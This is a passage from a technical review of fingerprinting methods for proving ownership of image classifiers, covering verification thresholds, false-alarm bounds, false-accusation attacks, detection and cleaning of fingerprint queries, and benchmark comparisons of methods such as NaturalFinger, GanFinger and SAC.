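With the means and standard deviations from the example above, the threshold is (8 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 0.6. The formula puts the threshold the same number of standard deviations from both means. The threshold is 0.2 below the derivatives' mean and 0.4 above the independent models' mean, both two standard deviations. The midpoint, 0.5, would be three standard deviations from the derivatives' mean but only one and a half from the independent models' mean. If either standard deviation is zero, Geng and colleagues use the midpoint.

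A suspect model reaches this threshold if it gives the expected label on at least three of the five pictures. Its final score is the share of the 40 fingerprints whose thresholds it reaches. Accuracy was highest when Geng and colleagues required a score of 0.45 to 0.50, or 18 to 20 fingerprints. Giving each fingerprint its own threshold, instead of using one for all, raised AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.812 to 0.893. These thresholds affect AUC, which normally doesn't depend on a threshold, because they determine the scores used to calculate it.

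Godinot and colleagues calibrate the threshold on unrelated models and report the share of copies detected when at most 5 per cent of the unrelated models trigger a false alarm. That error rate is high for an owner who tests many services. If 2 of 100 services run copies and the test detects 90 per cent of copies, it would flag 1.8 copies and 4.9 honest services on average, so nearly three quarters of the flagged services would be honest.

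### From the matching rate to a verdict

If a suspect gives the expected answer to 71 of 100 queries, its matching rate is 0.71, and with a threshold of 0.6 the owner counts it as a derivative. The 100 answers can be correlated, because the samples come from the same generator and the same pool, and one model answers all of them. An honest model that happens to resemble the protected model may therefore match on most of them. If an honest model had a 20 per cent chance of matching on each sample, independently of the others, the chance of 60 or more matches would be below one in ten million billion. But if 5 per cent of honest models resembled the protected model and matched on 80 per cent of samples, the false-alarm rate would be about 5 per cent with either 100 or 10,000 queries.

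More queries only make the estimate of one suspect's matching rate more precise. With a true rate of 0.5 and independently drawn samples, the standard error is 0.05 for 100 queries and 0.025 for 400. But in Godinot and colleagues' comparison, most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries. For IrisFP on small images of clothing, AUC rose from 0.838 with 20 queries to 0.963 with 200, and increasing the number to 800 added less than 0.8 per cent.

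Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, try to make the false-alarm rate calculable by choosing the expected answers in advance. The owner picks a pattern of 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo, and makes slight changes to pictures until the protected model's outputs reproduce it. In one version, each bit records whether the outputs for a picture before and after the change are similar. If an unrelated model produced $k$ bits by tossing a fair coin, its chance of getting at most a share $\tau$ of them wrong would be

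$$\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor \tau k \rfloor} \binom{k}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

With 256 bits and a $\tau$ of 0.316, a suspect model can get up to 80 bits wrong and still count as a match, and the chance of a false alarm is about one in a billion.

The coin-toss assumption doesn't hold for real models, though. When the service returned only labels, unrelated models got 36.9 per cent of the bits wrong on average in this version, not 50. A small change to a picture often doesn't change an unrelated model's label, so many of its bits have the same value and match the logo wherever the logo has that value. Even if the bits were independent, each with a 0.369 probability of being wrong, the chance of at most 80 wrong bits would be about 3.5 per cent. Shao and colleagues saw no false alarms in this setting, but the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply to it.

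### How much a clean record proves

Without a valid formula, the owner has to estimate the false-alarm rate by testing independent models. A test that wrongly flags a share $p$ of all such models will clear $n$ randomly chosen ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Yang and Lai found a range of thresholds at which NaturalFinger classified every model in FingerBench correctly, including 91 independent ones. With $n = 91$, the formula gives 3.2 per cent, so this result is compatible with a false alarm for about one independent model in 31.

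This bound assumes 91 independent draws, but the 91 models descend from 15 networks that Yang and Lai trained separately. Pruned or fine-tuned versions of one network tend to give similar answers, so a second version adds little information about honest models in general. If each family counts once, $n$ is 15 and the bound rises to 18 per cent. The right figure is probably between the two, because the treatments change the answers somewhat.

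Even 18 per cent is optimistic for two further reasons. Yang and Lai found the range of error-free thresholds using the same models, so any threshold in that range will make no errors on them. The 15 networks also share their training data, so they can't represent rivals' models trained on other data.

The same caution applies to FIT-Print, which had no false alarms in 144 comparisons. The formula gives an upper bound of 2.1 per cent on its false-alarm rate. But the models compared all descend from four source models, so there are only 12 pairings of a fingerprint with another family of models, which raises the bound to 22 per cent. In the same comparisons, IPGuard flagged 30.6 per cent of the unrelated models and MetaV 4.8 per cent, so false alarms are a practical problem for honest owners too.

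To lower the bound to 1 per cent, an owner would need to test 299 separately trained models without a false match. Training them would take about five months at the half-day per ImageNet model that Pan and colleagues estimated.

### False accusations

A dishonest owner can choose samples on which all competent models agree, most simply ordinary photographs. When Ren and colleagues used 100 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures as a fingerprint, unrelated networks of five architectures matched on 87 to 90 per cent of them. With a threshold of 60 per cent, all of these networks would count as stolen.

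Ren and colleagues' answer is to submit pairs. Each pair consists of an original photograph $x$ and a slightly changed version $x'$ that the protected model labels differently. For $K$ pairs, with $f_v$ for the protected model's label and $f_s$ for the suspect's, they compute

$$P_{\mathrm{ori}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{I}\bigl(f_v(x_i) \neq f_s(x_i)\bigr)$$

$$P_{\mathrm{conf}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{I}\bigl(f_v(x'_i) \neq f_v(x_i)\bigr)\,\mathbb{I}\bigl(f_v(x'_i) = f_s(x'_i)\bigr)$$

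where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $P_{\mathrm{ori}}$ is the rate of disagreement on the originals. $P_{\mathrm{conf}}$ is the matching rate on the changed pictures, counting only pairs in which the protected model's own label changes. The accuracy-robustness distance is $P_{\mathrm{conf}} - P_{\mathrm{ori}}$, and it replaces the plain matching rate in the verdict. The numbers below are invented, but the independent model's answers to ordinary photographs are in line with Ren and colleagues' results.

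| Pairs submitted | Suspect model | Changed pictures matched | Originals mismatched | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs | Derivative | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Genuine pairs | Independent | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The same ordinary photograph twice | Independent | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Ordinary photographs of a cat and a dog | Independent | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The third row shows how the defence works when both pictures in a pair are the same. The protected model's label doesn't change, so the pair doesn't count. The fourth row shows a gap in the defence. The formula doesn't measure whether the two pictures look alike, so a cheat can pair photographs of different animals, which nearly every competent model labels as the protected model does. Someone has to compare the pictures as well. This is easy for GanFinger, which limits the size of the change, but harder for a latent search.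 An owner could pair NaturalFinger's starting picture with its finished one, but the method doesn't limit how much they may differ.

Liu and colleagues describe an attack that comparing the pictures would not catch either. The accuser trains a few independent models, then looks for small pixel changes that make all of them and the accuser's own model give the same wrong label. Pictures that mislead several unrelated models often mislead others too. For conferrable examples, the accuser only has to drop the part of the search that keeps independent models from matching. The next table compares the three thresholds with innocent models' matching rates on these pictures, in per cent.

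| Task | Threshold from independent models | Average | Threshold from extracted copies | Innocent models' matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 57.5 | 87 | 94–99 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 14 | 30 | 46 | 73–94 |
| Face attributes | 21 | 28.5 | 36 | 68 |

The innocent model in the last row was Amazon's commercial Rekognition service, and Liu and colleagues knew nothing about how it was trained. On CIFAR-10, the attack took about 14 minutes, plus 18 minutes to train each of ten independent models. At least with the average threshold, it also worked when the accuser's own classifier was only 75 per cent accurate and the innocent one was 86 per cent accurate. The accuser needs training data similar to the suspect's, which may protect models trained on rare or private data.

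Liu and colleagues didn't attack a fingerprint made with a generator, but such fingerprints have no obvious protection against their attack. In GanFinger's test, a matching rate of 94 per cent on the changed pictures and 12 per cent disagreement on the originals would give a distance of 0.82, close to that of a real copy. An accuser who uses NaturalFinger could assign the same label to both groups in the pool.

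Liu and colleagues' verification rule counts a match only if the expected label is wrong, which excludes ordinary photographs. Without this rule, a cheat can submit pictures that are unusually easy to classify. Shao and colleagues made such pictures by reversing the fast gradient sign method to lower the classifier's error. They tested the pictures against ModelDiff, which compares a model's outputs for pairs of pictures. The average distance between unrelated dog classifiers fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 of real copies. However, Liu and colleagues' rule would also exclude many honestly made NaturalFinger samples, such as the greenish bird, for which the derivatives' expected answer is "bird", presumably the correct label.

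FIT-Print makes cheating harder because anyone making a false claim has to reproduce the whole registered pattern on other people's models. Shao and colleagues tried to forge a claim by adding independent models to the search, and the error rates of other unrelated models hardly changed. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the method resists false claims.

### What a court or arbiter would need

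Both papers on false claims rely on a trusted third party that records who had which model, and when. The owner registers a commitment, a cryptographic seal that fixes the model and the samples without revealing them. If two parties claim the same model, the one with the earlier date wins. The date also stops an accuser from making samples after seeing a rival's model. It doesn't stop the attack on Rekognition, because the pictures used in that attack work on models the accuser has never seen.

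The arbiter therefore has to test the samples as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the arbiter train several independent models and reject a claim if the samples flag all of them as stolen. This would catch ordinary photographs, easy pictures and pictures that mislead every model, and it works whether or not the expected labels are correct. But an accuser who files many claims can learn how the arbiter's models behave and make samples that flag other independent models but not those. Liu and colleagues propose limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

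Alternatively, the arbiter could generate the samples once a dispute arises. A fingerprint doesn't change the protected model, so the owner could register only the model beforehand. For NaturalFinger, the arbiter would have to train the pool and run the search, which takes a lot of computation but prevents the accuser from choosing the samples. A cryptographic proof that the owner followed the published procedure would avoid this work, but it would also have to cover the training of the protected model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

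They also want one threshold for all claims, set before the first claim arrives. IrisFP's individual thresholds don't meet this requirement, because they depend on the fingerprint and on reference models that the owner trained. The arbiter would have to recompute them with its own models.

An honest company can partly protect itself through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the matching rate under a false claim from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, which is below the average threshold but still above the threshold from independent models. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent, and adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

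Shao and colleagues note that no suitable registry exists yet and suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could run one. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp. Without timestamps, an accuser can query an innocent model and then make pictures that falsely implicate only that model. The arbiter's own models would give different answers to these pictures, just as they would with an honest fingerprint, so the check would not expose the fraud.

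## Keeping the inputs natural and testing whether they can be recognised

A sample that passes the screening is useful only if the suspect model's operator returns the model's real output. Ren and colleagues point out that an operator who notices an abnormal query can refuse it or return a wrong label. Suppose a copy would match on 90 per cent of samples and the threshold is 60 per cent. If its operator recognises 40 per cent of the samples and mislabels them, the matching rate drops to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the copy passes as an independent model. Wrong labels are harder for the owner to detect than refusals, because they look like the answers of an independent model.

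The operator will also mislabel some customers' pictures by mistake, but a thief can tolerate that. If the filter wrongly flags 3 per cent of ordinary pictures, the service loses at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, well within the 15 per cent relative loss that Maho and colleagues allow a thief. Instead of trying to recognise the samples, the operator can clean every incoming picture, for instance by blurring it slightly, in the hope of removing whatever makes the samples work.

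### Three meanings of "natural"

A "natural" input can mean one that looks ordinary to a person, is statistically close to the training data, or passes an automatic detector. An input can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

Most authors check only how the inputs look, usually by showing a few examples in the paper, as Ren and colleagues do for GanFinger and Geng and colleagues do for IrisFP. Geng and colleagues add that earlier studies rarely report stealthiness, because keeping the changes very small often weakens the fingerprint.

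People are poor at recognising generated images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged a selection of difficult cases and were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) did better, recognising 76 per cent of the generated images and 74 per cent of the photographs, though the figure for individual generated images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. A busy service would leave the checking to a program, which may detect traces that no person can see.

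Statistical closeness is a stricter standard. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, prove that if generated and real pictures have exactly the same distribution, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common kind. A fingerprint can't fully match the distribution of real pictures, even with a perfect generator, because the owner keeps only pictures on which copies and independent models disagree, and these are rare among ordinary photographs. The misclassified photographs that Godinot and colleagues use have the same problem, because a hundred of them in a row are an unusual set even though each one is real.

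Matching the training data on one statistic doesn't guarantee that generated inputs will go unrecognised either. *F-Drop&Match* (2021) describes GANs that learn to reproduce the frequencies of real CIFAR-100 pictures. The best of these GANs produced pictures whose frequency spectrum was closer to CIFAR-100's than that of real Tiny-ImageNet photographs (a gap of 4.16 against 4.47 on the paper's measure). But a linear classifier, one of the simplest detectors, still told the GAN's pictures from real ones with 83 per cent accuracy.

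The techniques that fingerprint makers use to keep inputs natural serve different standards:

| Technique | What it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator term | Closeness to the training data, as judged by one network | Other detectors may use traces that this network ignores |
| Limit on the size of the change | An ordinary look | A faint change can still form a pattern that no photograph contains |
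| Change in the frequency domain | An ordinary look | The change may stand out in the spectrum unless a discriminator checks that too |

The discriminator is an automatic detector, but passing it is only weak evidence that a picture would pass any other. The search can follow the discriminator's gradients, so it may find pictures that pass because of quirks specific to that network. Liu and Zhong's discriminator also scores the spectrum, which should help against detectors that analyse it.

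### NaturalFinger's detection test

Yang and Lai are among the few who tested their samples on a detector. They assumed the operator doesn't know what the samples look like but has 5,000 ordinary pictures. From these they made 5,000 pictures with random noise and used the fast gradient sign method to make 5,000 adversarial examples. They then trained a nine-layer network on all three kinds and ran it on samples from four fingerprinting methods. The detection rates are averages over three runs.

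| Method | What its samples are | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalFinger | Pictures from a GAN | 0.3% |
| MetaV | Almost empty images with slight noise | 48% |
| IPGuard | Adversarial examples | 85% |
| MetaFinger | Photographs with added noise | 100% |

If each run used the 100 samples of one fingerprint, 0.3 per cent means about one flagged picture in 300.

The detector flagged MetaFinger's and IPGuard's samples, which closely resemble its training examples. It missed about half of MetaV's samples, although these almost blank pictures would look odd to anyone. Yang and Lai also write that MetaV's samples don't follow the distribution of the training data. The detector therefore seems to recognise added noise and adversarial changes rather than unnaturalness in general.

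The detector's training data also contained no GAN images. The 0.3 per cent therefore shows that NaturalFinger's pictures don't look noisy or adversarial, which is an advantage over the other three methods, but it doesn't show that they would escape a detector made for generated images. Yang and Lai don't report how often the detector flagged real photographs, so the 0.3 per cent has no baseline.

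### How well detectors recognise generated images

A detector's results can depend heavily on its training data. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected images from 26 recent generators and ran 15 published detectors on them. Most were right about half the time, which is chance level. The researchers then retrained the detectors on 12,660 pictures from the collection, half of them real.

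| Detector | Generated images flagged, before → after retraining | Real photographs flagged, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.1% → 88.2% | 0.7% → 13.9% |
| LTD | 3.7% → 97.8% | 3.7% → 23.6% |
| CNND | 9.4% → 86.6% | 3.8% → 16.9% |

Before retraining, AIDE flagged an even smaller share of generated images than Yang and Lai's detector did, so a rate near zero can come entirely from the choice of training data. The right-hand column matters too, because a service that wrongly treated 14 per cent of its customers' pictures as generated would lose much of its value. Its operator would have to set a stricter threshold, which would catch fewer generated images.

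Detection is easier when all the images come from one known generator. Aczel and colleagues come closest to NaturalFinger's setting. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, then trained and tested detectors on its 32 by 32 pixel images. A very small network was right only 57.7 per cent of the time when given the pixels, but 98.5 per cent when given the frequency spectrum. ResNet-18, a larger standard network, reached 99.9 per cent on the pixels.

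GAN images of this size have weaknesses similar to those of that generator, which was not a GAN. In the *F-Drop&Match* experiments, a linear classifier recognised the output of an ordinary GAN with 90 per cent accuracy from the pixels and 92 per cent from the frequencies. Training the GAN to match the frequencies of real images lowered these figures to 81 and 85 per cent. The FID barely changed (15.2 to 14.7), so a good FID does not show that images are hard to detect.

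A detector made for SAGAN would therefore probably catch most of NaturalFinger's samples. This is uncertain because these experiments used random draws from a generator, while fingerprint samples come from a long search. The search could leave traces of its own, or the discriminator term could remove some.

An operator who doesn't know the generator has a harder task, though it may soon get easier. When Ding and colleagues tested their retrained detectors on two other collections, the best accuracies were 69.8 and 68.3 per cent. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 fakes that had circulated online and 638 photographs. The ten purely visual detectors averaged 58 per cent, with fakes and photographs weighted equally, and the best general-purpose model reached 79 per cent. Some of those fakes are small edits to real photographs, which are presumably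 harder to spot than fully generated pictures.

Newer detectors do much better on generators they were not trained on. The detector in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) was trained on a single generator and scored above 95 per cent on all seven benchmarks, including pictures collected online, where most other detectors scored between 46 and 75 per cent. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the best detector had an AUC of 0.934 for separating generated from real images on 14 recent generators, against 0.825 to 0.888 for the others. Using an older GAN does not avoid detection either, since *GenShield* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 94.9 per cent on a benchmark that includes several of them.

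The small size of CIFAR-10 pictures may help the owner a little. Aczel and colleagues found that most of their detectors were less accurate on medical scans at 32 pixels than at 128. But an owner would be unwise to rely on the operator not knowing the generator.

### Cleaning the queries

Liu and Zhong tested three ways of cleaning a query. Smoothing evens out differences between neighbouring pixels. Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel to one of fewer values, which removes most faint changes. The third method passes the picture through an autoencoder, which compresses and then reconstructs it, losing some fine detail.

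They report the results as an area. For each method they computed six AUCs, one for each of six ways of stealing or altering a model, and drew them as the corners of a hexagonal chart. With AUCs $a_1$ to $a_6$, the area is

$$\mathrm{ABP} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 60^\circ\,(a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_6 + a_6a_1).$$

Six perfect AUCs give an area of about 2.6, and six AUCs of 0.5, the chance level, give 0.65. The measure is flawed because it depends on the order of the corners. AUCs of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 give an area of 0.87, but the same values arranged alternately give zero.

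On CIFAR-10, Liu and Zhong's method did only moderately well, with an area of about 2, equivalent to six AUCs of 0.88. Three methods did better: MarginFinger; Zest, which queries models with partly masked pictures; and SAC-w, which compares how a model's answers to different samples correlate. On traffic signs, Liu and Zhong's method came first, but nearly all areas were below 1.3, equivalent to six AUCs of 0.71. On Tiny-ImageNet, it tied for first with Zest. Reconstruction by the autoencoder lowered its scores slightly, while smoothing and reduced colour depth did little harm.

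A method can score low after cleaning even if the cleaning had little effect. IPGuard stayed below 1.5 on CIFAR-10, but its AUCs on uncleaned pictures give an area of only about 1.6, if the corners follow the order in which Liu and Zhong list the attacks. The same calculation gives about 2.2 for their own method, so cleaning seems to have lowered its score only slightly.

Liu and Zhong cite the result on traffic signs as evidence that their samples are imperceptible, but surviving smoothing doesn't show this, because a bright sticker on a road sign would survive it too. They didn't test whether a detector recognises their samples.

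Yang and Lai report no cleaning test for NaturalFinger. Its samples might well survive one, since cleaning removes faint detail but leaves something like a greenish bird intact. MarginFinger also generates whole pictures, and its strong results on CIFAR-10 give this some support.

### What a fair test would include

Hoque and colleagues set a good example for detection tests because they vary what the detector's maker knows. One of the methods they examined is PublicCheck, which makes its inputs by changing latent vectors.

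| Fingerprints used to train the detector | PublicCheck inputs flagged | Ordinary pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PublicCheck only | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| Five methods, including PublicCheck | 98.7% | 3.3% |
| Four other methods | 54.4% | 3.1% |

These inputs are for tamper tests, so the rates may not apply to ownership fingerprints. Hoque and colleagues prove that unusual sensitivity to changes in a model makes inputs recognisable, but they attribute much of the detectors' success to traces of how the inputs were made, and ownership samples have such traces too. Yang and Lai test only detectors that have never seen the method. A fair test of NaturalFinger would also use a detector trained on fresh samples made with the same GAN and search.

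A test of whether the inputs can be recognised should compare ordinary photographs, photographs that the protected model misclassifies, random draws from the generator, and finished samples. If the detector flags misclassified photographs as often as finished samples, it is probably reacting to the pictures' difficulty. If it flags random draws just as often, the samples are recognisable because they come from the generator, and the search makes them little easier to detect. All detection rates should be given at the same false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs, say 1 per cent.

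The test should also check whether the queries can be recognised as a set. Hoque and colleagues' detectors examine one query at a time and ignore its timing and the customer's history, both of which a real service could use. A low detection rate per query can still expose a fingerprint test. Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of fingerprint samples and 1 per cent of ordinary pictures, with each flag independent of the others. Among 100 queries from one account, it would flag six or more in about 94 per cent of fingerprint tests, but for fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary customers.

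Tests of cleaning should report the matching rates of derivatives and independent models separately, alongside the service's remaining accuracy. Cleaning strong enough to erase a fingerprint may also make the service worse for its customers, and Liu and Zhong's areas don't show how much each method reduces accuracy.

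## How well the methods separate copies from unrelated models

A fingerprint has to separate derivatives from independent models even when nobody interferes with the queries. Researchers test this on models whose origins they know. Most groups assemble their own set of models, which makes their results hard to compare. Yang and Lai built FingerBench partly to provide a common test.

### NaturalFinger on FingerBench

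FingerBench contains 154 CIFAR-10 classifiers in 15 architectures. The 63 derivatives include the protected model itself, a ResNet18. Of the 91 independent models, 63 are mirror models, 14 are networks of other architectures trained from scratch, and 14 are ResNet18 networks distilled from those 14 networks.

NaturalFinger had the highest ARUC, 0.911, followed by MetaV with 0.778. NaturalFinger separated derivatives from independent models perfectly, so its AUC would be 1. Its ARUC means that the share of samples that matched was, on average, about 91 percentage points higher for derivatives than for independent models.

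Yang and Lai don't say whether the 154 models include the sixteen in the reference pool, which the samples were built to separate. Including them would make little difference, because even if all sixteen were sorted perfectly, the ARUC on the other models would still be about 0.90.

Much of MetaV's deficit may come from the ten adversarially trained models among the 63 derivatives. Adversarial training reduced matching rates on MetaV's and IPGuard's samples to zero. A method that missed all ten models at every threshold above zero could have an ARUC of at most 53/63, or about 0.84.

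The methods differ less under the other modifications. Under fine-tuning, every method except MetaFinger kept a gap of more than 95 percentage points between a derivative and its mirror. With up to 70 per cent of the weights pruned, NaturalFinger and MetaV both kept a gap of about 90 points. NaturalFinger stood out only under the strongest weight noise, where its gap of over 75 points was larger than any other method's.

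NaturalFinger also did well on architectures that its pool lacked. For distilled copies, the gap was close to 100 points on SE-ResNet18, VGG19 and Xception, larger than on some architectures in the pool. MetaV's samples transferred less well. Copies extracted with CIFAR-100 pictures were easier for all methods to detect than copies distilled on the protected model's own training pictures. Yang and Lai suggest that the different pictures make the extracted copies less similar to independent models.

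FingerBench has one protected model and one dataset, and 69 per cent of its independent models descend from a single network. If that network had happened to resemble the protected model more closely, uniqueness could have been much lower than 0.911. Repeating the test with several protected models would show how much the score depends on chance.

### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

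GanFinger's ARUC of 0.847 is lower than NaturalFinger's 0.911, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Ren and colleagues tested GanFinger on different models. They describe a library of 186 CIFAR-10 networks, on which GanFinger scored 0.175 higher than MetaFinger. The networks they list by type add up to 126. The missing 60 are probably the 40 networks used to train the generator and the 20 used to validate its samples. If the reported score covers all 186, it is too high, because GanFinger had already used a third of them.

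GanFinger's 126 listed networks include 101 derivatives, 75 of which are extracted copies, compared with 30 of 63 derivatives in FingerBench. This difference matters because extracted copies are the hardest to recognise. When all derivatives are compared with the same independent models, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind of derivative, weighted by their numbers. Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP on equal numbers of six kinds of derivative and report an overall AUC of 0.957. If the AUC for each kind stayed the same and the distillation figure were used for all extracted copies, AnaFP's overall AUC would be about 0.87 with FingerBench's mix and about 0.81 with GanFinger's.

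The scales differ too, because GanFinger's accuracy-robustness distance is lower than the plain matching rate whenever a copy disagrees with the protected model on some of the original photographs.

*MarginFinger* is the most extreme example. The paper reports an ARUC of only 0.186 on CIFAR-10 and 0.153 on Tiny-ImageNet, and describes these as improvements of 400 and 380 per cent over the leading competitor, so that competitor's ARUC must have been below 0.05 on both datasets. A year later, in a comparison by the same two researchers, MarginFinger had an AUC of 0.98 on CIFAR-10.

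These two figures are compatible. If every derivative matched on 59 per cent of the samples and every independent model on 40 per cent, AUC would be 1, but ARUC would be only 0.19.

The AUC of 0.98 is harder to reconcile with the 0.671 that Yang and colleagues measured for MarginFinger, also on CIFAR-10. In their tests, MarginFinger detected pruned copies perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.658 for fine-tuned ones. In the earlier comparison, fine-tuned copies scored 1.00, and pruning was the only modification that noticeably lowered the AUC, to 0.87. The two comparisons used protected models with different architectures (VGG16 and ResNet-18), and MarginFinger's inventors may have known better how to tune it. Neither paper explains why the pattern reversed.

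### Ten methods on three datasets

A comparison within one paper avoids some of these problems. Liu and Zhong tested ten methods against six kinds of model theft on three datasets, with a VGG16 classifier as the protected model. The table gives the average AUC over the six kinds of theft for seven of the methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhong's frequency-based generator | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
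| MarginFinger | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| SAC-w | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| SAC-m | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Zest | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| MetaFinger | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| IPGuard | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The two methods that use GANs lead on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, MarginFinger is the best method according to the text, but in the table SAC-w, which uses ordinary photographs, is ahead with a perfect score. MetaFinger's six results on CIFAR-10 are identical to its six on Tiny-ImageNet, which is probably a copying error.

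Some individual results are much worse than the averages. Of the 180 results, 50 have an AUC below 0.5, the level of chance, and 28 of those are among the 60 results for traffic signs. Liu and Zhong's own method has an AUC of 0.12 for traffic-sign classifiers that a thief extracted and then adversarially trained, which means that the independent model looked more like a copy than the real copy did in 88 per cent of comparisons. No method exceeded 0.54 on this attack, and the best one, IBSF, was designed to detect tampering rather than theft. The highest averages, 0.71, therefore come mostly from results on pruning, fine-tuning and transfer learning (retraining the copy for a related task).

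A result far below chance means that the test is systematically wrong. Many of these fingerprints are pictures that the protected model misclassifies, and adversarial training removes some of those mistakes from the copy. The copy may then repeat fewer of them than an unrelated classifier that hasn't been adversarially trained. Reversing the test wouldn't help, because it would then fail on other copies. SAC-m, for example, had an AUC of 0.02 on this attack but 1.00 on copies trained on the protected model's probabilities.

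### Fingerprints made from ordinary pictures

Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, introduced SAC, which is short for "sample correlation". Instead of comparing each answer with the protected model's answer, SAC looks at which pictures a model treats alike. For two pictures $i$ and $j$, a model returns lists of class probabilities $o_i$ and $o_j$, and their similarity is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot o_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert\,\lVert o_j\rVert}.$$

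It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have no class in common. SAC computes the similarities for every pair of $n$ pictures, once for the protected model and once for the suspect. The distance between the models is the average difference,

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl|C_{ij}^{\text{suspect}} - C_{ij}^{\text{protected}}\bigr|,$$

and a suspect below a chosen distance counts as a derivative.

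If the service returns only labels, SAC essentially compares how the models group the pictures. Suppose the protected model labels five pictures bird, bird, frog, frog and horse. A copy retrained to recognise plants might label them oak, oak, rose, rose and fern. None of its labels match, but it groups the pictures the same way, so the distance is zero. An unrelated model that labels them bird, frog, frog, bird and horse matches on three of the five pictures, but differs from the protected model on whether the two pictures share a label in four of the ten pairs.

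With labels alone, SAC had an AUC of 0.9 for copies whose last layer the thief had retrained for a new task, and 0.0 when the thief had retrained every layer. With full probabilities, both AUCs were 1.0.

One version of SAC, SAC-w, uses training pictures that the protected model and several copies distilled from it all misclassify. The other, SAC-m, pastes a patch of one photograph into another (CutMix) and needs no extra models. Preparing a fingerprint took 4.45 seconds with SAC-m, about 40 minutes with SAC-w and about seven hours with conferrable examples. On CIFAR-10, the average AUC was 0.99 for SAC-w and 1.00 for SAC-m. Using 100 photographs without pasting gave an average AUC of 0.94, but only 0.78 for adversarially trained extracted copies.

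Liu and Zhong attribute SAC-m's weakness on extracted copies to its similarity table, which they say a single changed label can badly disrupt. But with 100 pictures, one changed label affects at most 198 of the table's 10,000 entries, or about 2 per cent.

SAC-w's results depend heavily on the dataset. Guan and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.99 on Tiny-ImageNet, while Liu and Zhong found 0.50. Guan and colleagues kept only 100 of the 200 classes, because a model trained on half the pictures of all 200 would be right only about 40 per cent of the time. Liu and Zhong kept all 200, which could explain the gap. When a classifier gets most pictures wrong, its mistakes are no longer unusual and may be less useful for identifying it.

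FBI, the method of Maho and colleagues, also uses ordinary pictures. According to Godinot and colleagues, it needs about 100 queries. It compares two models by their mutual information, which measures how much one model's answer reveals about the other's:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the share of pictures that the protected model labels $a$ and the suspect labels $b$. Suppose each model labels half the pictures "bird" and the other half "frog". If the suspect always gives the opposite label to the protected model, their matching rate is zero but their mutual information is at its maximum. If the suspect's labels are independent of the protected model's, the matching rate is 50 per cent and the mutual information is zero. A thief therefore can't lower the mutual information by consistently swapping labels.

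### The simple baseline

Godinot and colleagues asked how well the simplest possible method would do. The owner takes ordinary pictures that the protected model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. They call this the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), after Tolstoy's remark that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

They also prove a bound that shows why mistakes are informative. Let $\alpha$ be the accuracy of the protected model, $\alpha'$ that of the suspect, and $\delta$ the share of all pictures on which the two disagree. When they disagree on a picture that the protected model gets right, the suspect must be wrong, so this happens on at most $1-\alpha'$ of all pictures. The remaining disagreements all fall on the protected model's mistakes. The chance that one randomly chosen mistake tells the two models apart is therefore at least

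$$\frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}.$$

If two models are each right 91 per cent of the time and disagree on 15 per cent of pictures, they disagree on at least 0.06/0.09, or 67 per cent, of the pictures that one of them gets wrong, compared with 15 per cent of pictures chosen at random.

Godinot and colleagues compared AKH with four published methods on two existing collections of models, ModelReuse (classifiers of flowers and dog breeds) and SACBench (the CIFAR-10 models from the SAC paper). The table shows the share of copies detected with 100 queries when at most 5 per cent of unrelated models are wrongly flagged as copies.

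| How the thief made the copy | Random pictures | AKH | SAC | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transfer learning | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruning | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
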